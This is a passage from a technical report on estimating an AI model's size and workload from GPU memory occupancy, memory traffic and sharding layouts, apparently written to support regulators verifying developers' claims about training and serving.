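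The South Korean company SK Telecom used a less aggressive version in production to pretrain its language model A.X K2, which took about 70 days on 512 B200s. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers kept the main parameters and gradients in 32 bits and Adam's averages in 16. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, plus 1 or 2 more if the program also holds a low-precision working copy of the weights.

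FlashOptim shrinks the 32-bit copy of the weights too. The 16-bit weights already contain most of that copy's information, so the program stores only the rounding error, in 8 bits. With 16-bit gradients and 8-bit averages, the total is 7 bytes per parameter. It falls to 5 if the program updates each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready and then deletes the gradient. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues saw no measurable loss of quality in tests of image classification, language-model pretraining and fine-tuning. However, deleting gradients early doesn't work when a developer adds up gradients over several microbatches before each update, which is common in large runs.

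**A different optimizer.** Muon, introduced in 2024, keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, and adjusts each matrix of updates so that no single direction dominates. Replacing Adam with Muon reduces the conventional 16 bytes per parameter to about 12. Muon works only on matrices, so developers usually keep Adam for the remaining parameters, such as the table that converts tokens into numbers. These are a small share of a large model. *MUON-RT* assumes 1%, which adds 0.04 bytes to the average.

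This change has already reached very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon, including one with 1.6 trillion parameters. In V4.1-Flash, 196 billion of the 748 billion parameters are in lookup tables. DeepSeek trained these with another method that keeps only one average, because Adam would have needed a lot of extra memory for them. According to the same report, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, two other Chinese models, use a version of Muon. For recent Chinese open-weight models, 12 is probably a better first guess than 16. The leading American companies publish much less about their training, so outsiders can't tell which figure fits their models.

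*MuonQ* (2026) stores the one remaining average in 4 bits and reports 7.3 times less memory for optimizer averages, with slightly worse predictions. That would bring the total to about 8.5 bytes per parameter. The lowest figure for training all of a model's parameters is 4 bytes per parameter, from *BitSparse*. It assumes Muon, 16-bit numbers throughout and early deletion of gradients, which leaves only the weights and one average in memory. *BitSparse* assumes this setup to analyze memory use, and the setup omits the 32-bit copy that protects small updates, so a large pretraining run may not be able to go that low.

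**8-bit and 4-bit formats.** Many developers now train with 8-bit arithmetic, and some prepare their models for 4-bit use. This reduces training memory by much less than half, because the smaller format applies mainly to the working weights and the multiplications, while the optimizer keeps its high-precision copy. Storing the working weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves 1 byte per parameter, which lowers the total from 16 bytes to 15.

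Late in the training of DeepSeek-V4, for example, DeepSeek prepares the model's expert weights for 4-bit storage. In each step, the program rounds the optimizer's 32-bit copy of these weights to 4 bits, then converts the result to 8 bits for the calculation. The model learns to tolerate the rounding, but the 32-bit copy stays in memory throughout. When the finished model answers requests, the 32-bit copy is gone and each expert weight takes half a byte.

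Small number formats therefore widen the gap between training and serving. A conventional model takes 16 bytes per parameter in training and 2 in serving, a ratio of 8. A model trained with Muon at 12 bytes per parameter and served at half a byte has a ratio of 24. With 1.6 trillion parameters, it would take about 19 terabytes in training and 0.8 in serving. Both kinds of memory use can occur in the same reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek uses the 4-bit weights to generate text and the full model states to train on it.

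**Low-rank fine-tuning.** A developer can adapt a finished model by freezing its weights and training only small added matrices, called adapters, a method known as LoRA. Frozen weights need no gradients, averages or 32-bit copy. If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the model, and each adapter parameter takes the full 16 bytes, they add 0.16 bytes per model parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model would then need about 151 gigabytes plus activations, compared with 140 for its weights alone. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits, which reduces the 151 gigabytes to about 46. The fixed contents of memory are therefore almost the same size in this kind of training as in serving.

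Some training methods need more than 16 bytes per parameter. In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model, the teacher, which also has to be in memory at some point. *MUON-RT* considers a teacher that is a slowly changing copy of the model being trained. With everything in 32 bits, the teacher adds 4 bytes per parameter, for a total of 20 with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and about 16 with Muon. A reading of 16 bytes per parameter could therefore come from Muon with a teacher as well as from the classic recipe.

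| Training recipe | Weights | Gradients | High-precision copy | Averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, mixed precision | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Adam, 8-bit working weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Adam as in A.X K2 | up to 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12–14 |
| Muon, mixed precision | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Adam, 8-bit averages | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Muon, 4-bit average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
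| FlashOptim with AdamW | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| FlashOptim, gradients deleted early | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Muon, all 16-bit, gradients deleted early | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| LoRA, 16-bit frozen weights | 2 | – | – | – | 2.16 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit frozen weights | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.66 |

All figures are bytes per model parameter. The LoRA and QLoRA totals include 0.16 bytes for the adapters.

### From an occupancy reading to a range of sizes

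If M is the live memory of one replica, k is the number of bytes per parameter and X is everything else (activations, cache and temporary data), then the number of parameters is

N = (M − X) / k

A regulator who can read M but not X can set X to zero to get an upper limit of M / k. A reading of 1,120 gigabytes gives the following limits.

| What the chips are doing | Bytes per parameter | Most parameters that fit in 1,120 GB |
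|---|---|---|
| Training with AdamW and a 32-bit teacher | 20 | 56 billion |
| Training with Adam, mixed precision | 16 | 70 billion |
| Training with Muon, mixed precision | 12 | 93 billion |
| Training with FlashOptim | 7 | 160 billion |
| Training with Muon, all 16-bit, gradients deleted early | 4 | 280 billion |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 16-bit frozen weights | 2.16 | 519 billion |
| Serving, 16-bit weights | 2 | 560 billion |
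| Serving, 8-bit weights | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 0.66 | 1.7 trillion |
| Serving, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 2.2 trillion |

The limits differ by a factor of 40. If the developer is known to be training all of the model's parameters, the limits range from 56 to 280 billion parameters, a factor of 5. Most of the remaining range comes from recipes that few developers are likely to use for a very large pretraining run. With Adam or Muon in mixed precision, the limit is between 70 and 93 billion parameters.

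The true number is lower, because X is never zero. In Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' uncompressed run, about a third of peak memory held something other than model states. If the same share applied here, the Adam estimate would fall from 70 billion to about 48 billion. That share comes from one fine-tuning run on a small model, though, and longer texts or a larger microbatch would change it.

Occupancy gives no useful lower limit on model size. A server running Llama-3-8B needs only 16 gigabytes for the model's weights, and the cache for about 8 million tokens could fill the other 1,104. Training a small model can also fill a large memory if the developer processes many texts at once, which tends to use the chips more efficiently.

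Occupancy is therefore better evidence against a claim that a model is large than against a claim that it is small. If a developer says it is training a 70-billion-parameter model with Adam in mixed precision, but a replica's live memory never exceeds 500 gigabytes, then either part of the statement is wrong or part of the model is stored outside HBM. If the developer instead says the model has 7 billion parameters, a reading of 1,120 gigabytes doesn't disprove it. The model states would take 112 gigabytes, and the regulator would have to ask what fills the rest.

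## How many bytes training and serving move

Reading a model's weights a thousand times generates a thousand times as much traffic as reading them once, but the weights take up the same amount of memory. To work out a model's size from traffic, a regulator therefore needs to know how often the program reads each weight. This is fairly simple for serving, where each decode step normally reads every weight once, but in training it depends on how the developer divides up the text.

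### The traffic in one training step

Suppose a model is small enough to train on one chip, using Adam in mixed precision. The text for one update usually produces more activations than the chip can hold, so the program splits the text into microbatches. It runs the forward and backward passes on each microbatch in turn and adds the gradients to a running total. After the last microbatch, the optimizer updates the model.

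| Stage | Bytes read per parameter | Bytes written per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: weights | 2 | 0 |
| Backward pass: weights | 2 | 0 |
| Adding to the gradient total | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for each microbatch** | **6** | **2** |
| Update: gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Update: 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 |
| Update: Adam's two averages | 8 | 8 |
| Update: new 16-bit weights | 0 | 2 |
| **Total for each update** | **14** | **14** |

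Each microbatch therefore moves about 8 bytes per parameter, and each update moves about 28. Some programs keep gradients in 32 bits, which raises these figures to 12 and 30. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues did this in their uncompressed runs.

Activations add more traffic. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (2024) counts 2 bytes for every number in a 16-bit matrix multiplication's two inputs and its result. One input is the weights, which the table already covers, and the other input and the result are activations. A standard transformer layer has four weight matrices, whose inputs and outputs total 16h numbers per token, or 32h bytes, in the forward pass, where h is the hidden size. The backward pass does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so the total is about 96h bytes per token per layer.

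The traffic for one step is then

bytes per step = N × (8m + 28) + 96 × h × L × T

where N is the number of parameters, m is the number of microbatches, L is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens the chip processes in the step.

### A worked example

An example model has 3 billion parameters, 26 layers and a hidden size of 3,072. Its model states fill 48 gigabytes, so it fits on an H100. Each training step has 16 microbatches of 4,096 tokens, or 65,536 tokens.

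| Source of traffic | Calculation | Bytes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 16 × 8 × 3 billion | 384 GB |
| Update | 28 × 3 billion | 84 GB |
| Activations | 96 × 3,072 × 26 × 65,536 | 502 GB |
| Total | | 970 GB |

At 6 operations per parameter per token, the step takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 3 seconds on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Memory traffic over that time averages 320 gigabytes a second, about a tenth of the H100's memory bandwidth.

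Real traffic would be higher. Between the multiplications, a layer normalizes its activations, applies a simple function to each one and adds its output to its input. If the program runs these operations as separate kernels, each kernel reads its data from HBM and writes the result back. By a rough count, that would raise activation traffic to about 1,200 gigabytes and the total to about 1,700 gigabytes. Programs often combine, or fuse, several operations into one kernel to avoid these extra reads and writes.

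### Why the model's size cancels out

Dividing the weight traffic by the number of operations gives

bytes per operation = N × (8m + 28) / (6 × N × T) = (8m + 28) / (6 × T)

Weight traffic and operations are both proportional to the number of parameters, so their ratio depends only on the number of tokens and how the developer splits them up. In the example, weight traffic is about 1 byte for every 2,500 operations.

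A model with half as many layers would have about half as many parameters. Trained on the same microbatches, it would move half as many bytes per step, but each step would take half as long, so traffic counters would show nearly the same total for both models after an hour. If the developer of the original model instead used 32 microbatches of 2,048 tokens, weight and gradient traffic would double to 768 gigabytes, even though the model and the amount of text were the same.

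Activation traffic gives a weak signal of model size. A layer's activations grow in proportion to its hidden size, h, while its operations grow with the square of h, so the chip does about 0.75h operations per byte of activation traffic. This ratio is about 2,300 for a hidden size of 3,072 and 6,100 for one of 8,192. But running the small operations as separate kernels can change activation traffic by more than a factor of two, which is nearly as large as the difference between those ratios. Hidden size also doesn't determine the parameter count, because the number of layers varies.

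### The update burst

A regulator who could pick out a single microbatch would still have trouble estimating the model's size, because activations add to the traffic. In the example, each microbatch moves 24 gigabytes of weights and gradients and 31 gigabytes of activations. Dividing the 55-gigabyte total by 8 bytes per parameter gives 6.9 billion parameters, more than twice the true number.

The update is a much better target because it involves no activations. In the example it moves 84 gigabytes, and dividing that by 28 bytes per parameter gives exactly 3 billion parameters. The update also looks different from the rest of the step, since traffic jumps, half of it is writes, and the matrix units are nearly idle. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the optimizer does only about a dozen arithmetic operations on each gradient, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

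The burst would last 42 milliseconds in a step of about 3 seconds if the H100 in the example moved 2 terabytes a second during the update. On an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, Kukreja and colleagues found that a well-optimized Adam update used 61% of the chip's achievable bandwidth. A simpler version, which runs the update as many small kernels, used 24%.

At its default interval of one second, Nvidia's DCGM tool would barely register the burst. Its DRAM active reading would rise from about 0.09 to 0.11. At the shortest interval of a tenth of a second, the reading could reach 0.3 if the whole burst fell within one sample. Running totals of bytes read and written, sampled every few milliseconds, would capture nearly all of the burst.

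The regulator would still need to know the training recipe. If the weights, gradients and averages are all in 16 bits, the update moves 14 bytes per parameter. With FlashOptim's compressed states, it moves about 12. A burst of 84 gigabytes could therefore come from a model with 3, 6 or 7 billion parameters, depending on the recipe. Muon also changes the shape of the burst, because its update includes several matrix multiplications that keep the matrix units busy.

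Some programs have no burst. FORGE updates each small tile of weights inside the same kernel that calculates its gradient, so the gradient never reaches HBM. This cuts the traffic of an all-16-bit update from 16 bytes per parameter (including the initial gradient write) to 12. On Llama-3.1-8B with 512 tokens per step, it shortened the step from 134 milliseconds to 110.

FORGE speeds up training less when each step has more tokens, because the update is then a smaller part of the work. It was up to 1.69 times as fast as the simple version of Adam at 2,048 tokens per step and 1.37 times as fast at 8,192. Large pretraining runs process many tokens between updates, so they have less speed to gain, but they still save memory. A clear burst is good evidence of training, but its absence is only weak evidence that no training is happening, because developers have ordinary reasons to adopt software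 that removes it.

### The traffic in one decode step

Singh gives the traffic of a decode step as the sum of two parts:

bytes per step = N × w + b × s × c

- w is the number of bytes per weight.
- b is the number of requests in the batch.
- s is the number of tokens in each conversation so far.
- c is the size of the key-value cache per token.

Each decoding step reads the model's weights from memory once, however many requests share the step. For a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form, a step therefore moves at least 140 gigabytes, summed over all the chips that hold the replica. Nearly all of this traffic is reads, since Llama-3-70B writes only about 0.33 megabytes of new cache per request per step, plus some small temporary results.

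If Llama-3-70B serves 64 users at once, each with a conversation of 2,000 tokens, each decoding step reads 140 gigabytes of weights and 42 gigabytes of cache. A regulator who divided the 182-gigabyte total by 2 bytes per parameter would get 91 billion parameters, which is 30% too high. For training, the same calculation would be useless unless the regulator also knew the number of microbatches and the activation traffic.

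The error grows quickly with larger batches and longer conversations, because each request has its own cache, which grows with the conversation. Singh calculates that Llama-3-70B's cache traffic equals its weight traffic at 427,000 tokens with one request, 13,400 tokens each with 32 requests, and 1,700 each with 256. Beyond those lengths, dividing the traffic by 2 bytes per parameter gives more than twice the model's true size.

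A regulator could reduce this error by using the lowest traffic per step over a day or a week. The cache shrinks when few people use the service, but a conventional model still reads all its weights. With one request of 1,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B moves 140.3 gigabytes per step, and the estimate is almost exact.

A byte counter doesn't record where one step ends and the next begins, and steps often last only tens of milliseconds, too short for common monitoring tools to separate. An observer can instead estimate the step rate by sending the service a request and timing the answer. If each step adds one token to every request, a user who receives 40 tokens a second is being served at 40 steps a second. At that rate, a replica that moves 5.6 terabytes a second would move 140 gigabytes per step.

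Estimating a model's size from step time alone would be less reliable than using a traffic reading. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) divides the bytes a step must move by the chip's rated bandwidth to get the shortest possible step time, then compares this with measured step times for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. As the title indicates, memory can limit the speed of decoding for a single user even when the chip isn't using its full bandwidth. In that case, a regulator who multiplied the step time by the full bandwidth would overestimate the model's size.

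### When a step doesn't read every weight once

**Mixture-of-experts models.** For a single request, a mixture-of-experts model reads only the experts that the router picks. With more requests in the batch, different tokens need different experts, and the step ends up reading most of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of its expert layers and picks 8 of them for each token, besides one that it always uses. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, the average number of parameters read per step would be:

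| Requests in the batch | Parameters read per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37 billion |
| 32 | about 430 billion |
| 128 | about 660 billion |
| All experts in use | 671 billion |

On a quiet server, traffic per step would indicate the number of active parameters, and on a busy one it would come close to the total. A regulator who saw both readings would learn more than occupancy can show, because the formula for training compute uses the number of active parameters. But unlike with a conventional model, the lowest reading of the week doesn't give the full size. The cache matters less here because DeepSeek-V3's is compact. At 70 kilobytes per token, 128 conversations of 10,000 tokens would add about 90 gigabytes per step, compared with 660 gigabytes of 8-bit weights.

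**Quantized weights.** Developers often store weights in 8 or 4 bits for serving, a practice called quantization. Traffic of 140 gigabytes per step could therefore come from 70 billion parameters in 16 bits, 140 billion in 8 bits or 280 billion in 4 bits. Occupancy also depends on the number format, so comparing it with traffic doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An operation counter would help if the regulator also knew how many tokens the server had processed, because the model does about 2 operations per active parameter per token in any format, plus some for attention.

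In speculative decoding, a small model, or a part of the full model that needs less computation, drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The full model still reads its weights once per pass, but each pass can add several tokens to the answer. If a 70-billion-parameter model accepts an average of three tokens per pass, it moves about 47 gigabytes per token. A regulator who timed the tokens and assumed one per pass would estimate 23 billion parameters. Reading the draft model's weights adds back some traffic, usually much less than the method saves.

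**Looped models** are experimental language models that run the same block of layers several times for each token. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes a way of drafting tokens with them. If the block is too large for the chip's cache, the chip has to read it from memory again on every loop, so a model that ran its whole stack of layers four times would look about four times its real size. Of these complications, only looping makes a conventional estimate too high by a fixed factor, which a regulator could correct for by learning the number of loops.

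Servers also have to read prompts, and many programs process part of a new prompt in the same pass as the decode steps of other requests. This adds activation traffic and makes the passes uneven. A regulator who knows the number format and can count the passes can still estimate a served model's size fairly closely from the traffic per step. In training, the regulator would measure the update burst instead.

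### The roofline model

The roofline model uses a program's arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of traffic) to predict the highest speed the program can reach:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the maximum speed rises in a straight line and then goes flat at the chip's balance point. Below that intensity, the processor has to wait for data.

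An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 terabytes a second, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte. Nvidia's specifications list twice that operation rate, but the higher figure applies only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Singh puts the balance point at 281 for the B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X. CPUs have much lower balance points, and *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives an example of 20.

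A 2-byte weight is used in 2 operations for each token that uses it, so a program must process roughly 300 tokens each time it reads the weights to reach the H100's balance point. Activation traffic raises this number slightly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) calculates that multiplying by an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix takes 324 tokens to reach 300 operations per byte.

The formulas above give these intensities:

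| Workload | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B decoding, 1 short request | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B decoding, 64 requests of 128,000 tokens | 11 |
| Llama-3-70B decoding, 64 requests of 2,000 tokens | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B training, 512 tokens per step | 150 |
| *H100 balance point* | *295* |
| 3-billion-parameter model training, separate kernels | 710 |
| 3-billion-parameter model training, least traffic | 1,200 |
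| Llama-3-70B reading a 4,096-token prompt | 2,500 |

Decoding stays well below the balance point in every row. Adding requests helps only while the conversations are short, because each new request adds cache traffic along with its operations. Singh shows that for Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens, even an unlimited batch can't exceed an intensity of 11.3 operations per byte. *WaveFront Decoding* finds a similar limit for its looped models, whose highest possible intensity is between 1/22 and 1/5 of the balance points of the two GPUs it considers.

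The balance point of 295 does not reliably separate training from serving. Prompt reading is part of serving, yet it has the highest intensity in the table, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also places it near or beyond the balance point. Kukreja and colleagues' run of Llama-3.1-8B was training, but its 512 tokens per step were too few to make good use of each read of the weights. Researchers have measured the same kind of overlap between training and serving on real chips.

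Intensity also changes with the number of chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) points out that splitting a multiplication across more GPUs shrinks at least one dimension of each piece, so each chip does less work per byte. With 8-bit numbers, a multiplication with three equal dimensions reaches an H100's balance point when each dimension is about 900.

### Can traffic limit the number of operations?

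Heim and colleagues suggest using memory traffic to help estimate how many operations a customer has performed. Without knowing the workload, that estimate would be very loose, since the table shows that a terabyte of traffic could accompany 10¹² operations or 2.5 × 10¹⁵. A regulator might settle for an upper limit, because the number of bytes a chip has moved may limit how many operations it could have performed.

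Multiplying matrices requires a minimum number of transfers between fast and slow memory. In *I/O Complexity*, Hong and Kung (1981) modeled a computer with a small fast memory and an unlimited slow one. They represented a calculation as a network of points, with red pebbles marking values in fast memory and blue pebbles marking values in slow memory. The program can calculate a value only when all its inputs have red pebbles, and the number of red pebbles is limited. Copying a value from one memory to the other counts as one transfer. Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes at least on the order of n³/√S transfers, where S is the number of values that fast memory can hold.

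An H100 has a 50-megabyte cache, which holds 25 million 16-bit numbers. Suppose the chip is multiplying two matrices and the cache holds a 5,000-by-5,000 block of the product. The chip reads 5,000 numbers from each matrix, multiplies every possible pair, and adds each result to the matching entry in the block. It does 50 million operations and moves 10,000 numbers, which is 5,000 operations per number, or 2,500 per byte.

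Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, proved that no ordering of the work does significantly better on large matrices. In round terms, their result is

operations ≤ numbers moved × √(numbers the cache can hold)

The exact constant matters for this purpose. Smith and colleagues list earlier proofs with weaker constants, including one from 2004 that would have allowed about 14,000 operations per byte.

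Applied to an H100, the formula gives a limit of about 2,500 operations per byte. This is a rough calculation from those theorems, not a published result about the chip. The limit is useful only when it implies a speed below the chip's known peak, which happens when memory traffic is below about 400 gigabytes a second, or roughly an eighth of the maximum.

In the worked example, the chip moved 320 gigabytes a second while running at 40% of its peak speed. That traffic would give a limit of 81% of peak, which is valid but not very informative. If the program used separate kernels, traffic would exceed 400 gigabytes a second, and the limit would be above the chip's peak and so add nothing. For a chip decoding at full bandwidth, the limit would be about eight and a half times the peak.

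The calculation works best on chips that are supposed to be idle. If DRAM active averages 0.01, traffic is about 34 gigabytes a second, and by this reasoning the chip is running at no more than 8 or 9% of its peak speed. A company could use such a reading to support a claim that its chips were nearly unused.

The 2,500 figure is a little too low for a strict limit because it leaves out some of the chip's fast memory. According to Nvidia, each of the H100's 132 processor units has 256 kilobytes of its own. Counting this memory raises the figure to about 3,200, and also counting the registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use, raises it to about 3,800. Traffic would then have to be below a thirteenth of the maximum for the limit to help. With 8-bit numbers and the 50-megabyte cache alone, the threshold is about a twelfth.

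The theorem's assumptions are a more serious problem. It covers one large matrix multiplication, done in the ordinary way, with no calculation repeated. A program that keeps multiplying the same small matrices can run almost entirely from the cache, as Nvidia's A100 test program did. *Minimizing Communication in Numerical Linear Algebra*, by Ballard, Demmel and colleagues, extends the result to many other matrix calculations, but each calculation must still meet the conditions of the proof that covers it.

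Fusion pushes ordinary AI work past the limit. Modern attention kernels multiply queries by keys and then the result by values, without writing the intermediate scores to HBM. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling* therefore counts only the inputs and outputs of the whole operation. For one attention head that compares every token in a 32,768-token text with every other, this gives about 16,000 operations per byte. Attention is a small part of the work when texts are short, so the 2,500 figure may hold for a whole training step, but it becomes less reliable as texts get longer.

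A regulator with access to the chip's other counters could estimate operations directly. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum. In controlled tests, the result came within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true share of peak speed. Across 608 real training jobs, it correlated at 0.78 with the figures the training software reported. The regulator could then check that estimate against memory traffic. If the two implied far more than 2,500 operations per byte over a long period, the regulator would have reason to ask whether the program was running very long texts or working from the cache, or whether the reading was faulty.

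## Sharding: why one chip's reading does not give the model's size

At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model states of a 400-billion-parameter model take 6.4 terabytes, or 80 times the memory of an H100. A developer has to spread them over many chips. Some methods give every chip a full copy of certain data, while others give each chip only a small part. Two chips with the same occupancy can therefore be used for models of very different sizes.

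### Ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different texts. After the backward pass, the chips average their gradients and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. Model states take 16 bytes per parameter on each chip, regardless of the number of chips. A regulator could therefore estimate the model's size from one chip's reading, but plain data parallelism suits only small models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy would have to fit on one tile of a GPU in the Aurora supercomputer, but the model states exceed the tile's 64 gigabytes of memory.

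Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips. Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) explains that the chips all receive the same input, multiply it by their own parts of the matrix and then combine the results. The next calculation has to wait for the combined result, so developers usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest.

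Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into stages and places each stage on its own chip or group of chips. Microbatches pass from one stage to the next, so some stages are idle at the beginning and end of each step. Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Dive into Big Model Training*, put this idle time at (p − 1)/m of the useful time, where p is the number of stages and m the number of microbatches. With 16 stages and 64 microbatches that is 23%, so developers avoid using more stages than they need.

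In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can also put different experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. Each token is sent to the chips that hold its experts. Expert parallelism doesn't split the other parts of each layer, such as attention, and each chip in the group usually keeps a copy of them.

Context parallelism splits a long text among chips. It reduces the activations on each chip but leaves the parameters undivided.

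Large runs combine several of these methods. If a developer uses 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, one replica of the model is split across 128 chips, each holding roughly 1/128 of the parameters.

### Dividing the copies: the ZeRO stages

Plain data parallelism wastes memory, because every chip stores the same optimizer states as all the others. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO to remove this duplication in three stages. The general name for the technique is sharded data parallelism, and PyTorch's version is called FSDP. For N parameters and D chips:

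| Method | What the chips divide | Bytes of model states per chip | 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | nothing | 16N | 120 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | optimizer states | 4N + 12N/D | 31.4 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | optimizer states and gradients | 2N + 14N/D | 16.6 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | optimizer states, gradients and weights | 16N/D | 1.9 GB |

A chip needs the 12 bytes per parameter of optimizer states (Adam's averages and the 32-bit weights) only to update parameters, so in stage 1 each chip stores these states for 1/D of the parameters, updates those parameters, and sends the new weights to the others. Stage 2 divides the gradients the same way. When the backward pass finishes with a group of gradients, the chips sum their results, and only the chip responsible for those parameters keeps the sum.

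In stage 3, no chip stores the whole model. In both the forward and backward passes, the chips gather each layer's weights from one another just before using them and discard them afterward. Mehta calculates that for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips, stage 3 cuts the model states from 1,120 gigabytes per chip to 140, while the data each chip exchanges per step rises from 245 gigabytes to 368. Each chip also needs room for the layer it has just gathered, which takes about 1.6 gigabytes with a hidden size of 8,192, or twice as much if the program fetches the next layer early.

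In stages 1 and 2, adding chips can reduce the memory used on each chip only so far, because every chip still holds 4 bytes per parameter in stage 1 and 2 bytes in stage 2. If a regulator knew that a developer used stage 1 and split the model in no other way, a full 80-gigabyte chip would mean the model had at most 20 billion parameters, but there is no such limit with stage 3.

### One reading, many models

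Suppose a chip holds 50 gigabytes of model states, and the regulator has somehow excluded activations and temporary data. The possible model sizes are:

| Chips sharing the work | Plain data parallelism | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 billion | 9.1 billion | 13 billion | 25 billion |
| 128 | 3.1 billion | 12 billion | 24 billion | 400 billion |
| 1,024 | 3.1 billion | 12 billion | 25 billion | 3.2 trillion |

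The largest figure is about 1,000 times the smallest, even though every cell assumes the same optimizer and number formats. The largest figure is also a realistic size for a current model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion.

Researchers have trained models of different sizes that put nearly the same load on each chip. *Piper* (2026), which describes a framework for training mixture-of-experts models, reports training 862 billion parameters on 512 GPUs and 1.7 trillion on 1,024. The researchers enlarged the model by adding experts and chips in proportion, so both runs averaged about 1.7 billion parameters per GPU.

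The same model can also take up different amounts of memory per chip, depending on how many chips share it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Nvidia GB200s and on 1,024 H100s. If each cluster divided one set of model states evenly, each GB200 would hold 42 gigabytes and each H100 would hold 10.5.

### Adding up all the chips

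A regulator could try to solve this by reading every chip and adding up the results. If 1,024 chips hold 50 gigabytes of model states each, the total is 51.2 terabytes, and dividing by 16 bytes gives 3.2 trillion parameters. That is correct if the chips hold one replica between them. But they might instead form 8 groups of 128, each with a complete copy of a 400-billion-parameter model, or 128 groups of 8, each with a copy of a 25-billion-parameter model. All 1,024 chips would show 50 gigabytes in each case. The total gives only the product of model size and number of replicas:

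total model states = 16 × N × R

where R is the number of replicas. PyTorch's FSDP offers this arrangement as a standard option called hybrid sharding, in which the chips divide the model within a group and every group holds the same model. Larger groups save memory, and smaller ones save communication.

Serving has the same problem. A company might serve a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 H100s, with each pair of chips holding one copy of the 16-bit weights. The 500 copies would total 70 terabytes, the same as the 16-bit weights of a single model with 35 trillion parameters.

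The total is harder to interpret when each chip holds a full copy of some states but only a share of others. In stage 1, the sum over D chips is 4ND + 12N bytes, so dividing by 16 overstates the parameter count by a factor of (D + 3)/4. In stage 2, the factor is (D + 7)/8. For Rajbhandari and colleagues' 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, the regulator would estimate 126 billion parameters in stage 1 and 67 billion in stage 2.

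Xu and colleagues took this further on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Frontier's links between servers are slow compared with those inside a GPU, so they split each copy of the weights over two devices, the gradients over eight, and the optimizer states over all the devices in the run. Each pair also keeps a second, 8-bit copy of the weights for the backward pass.

| State | Bytes per parameter on each device, with 384 devices |
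|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, divided by 2 | 1 |
| 8-bit weights, divided by 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradients, divided by 8 | 0.25 |
| Optimizer states, divided by 384 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.78 |

Xu and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model on up to 384 devices. By these figures, each device would hold about 36 gigabytes of model states, and all 384 together would hold 13.7 terabytes. Dividing that total by 16 bytes per parameter gives 855 billion parameters, 43 times the true number. In this layout, a single device is the better guide to model size, because nearly all of the 1.78 bytes per parameter stays the same however many devices are used. A regulator who knew the layout could divide one device's 36 gigabytes by 1.78 and get 20 billion.

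Without knowing the layout, the regulator can still use the total as an upper limit on the model's size, as long as the chips hold all of the model states, though the limit may be very loose.

### The layout of Llama 3 405B

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta used 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism to split each replica of the model across 128 chips, and ran 128 replicas. Each chip was therefore responsible for about 3.2 billion of the model's 405 billion parameters.

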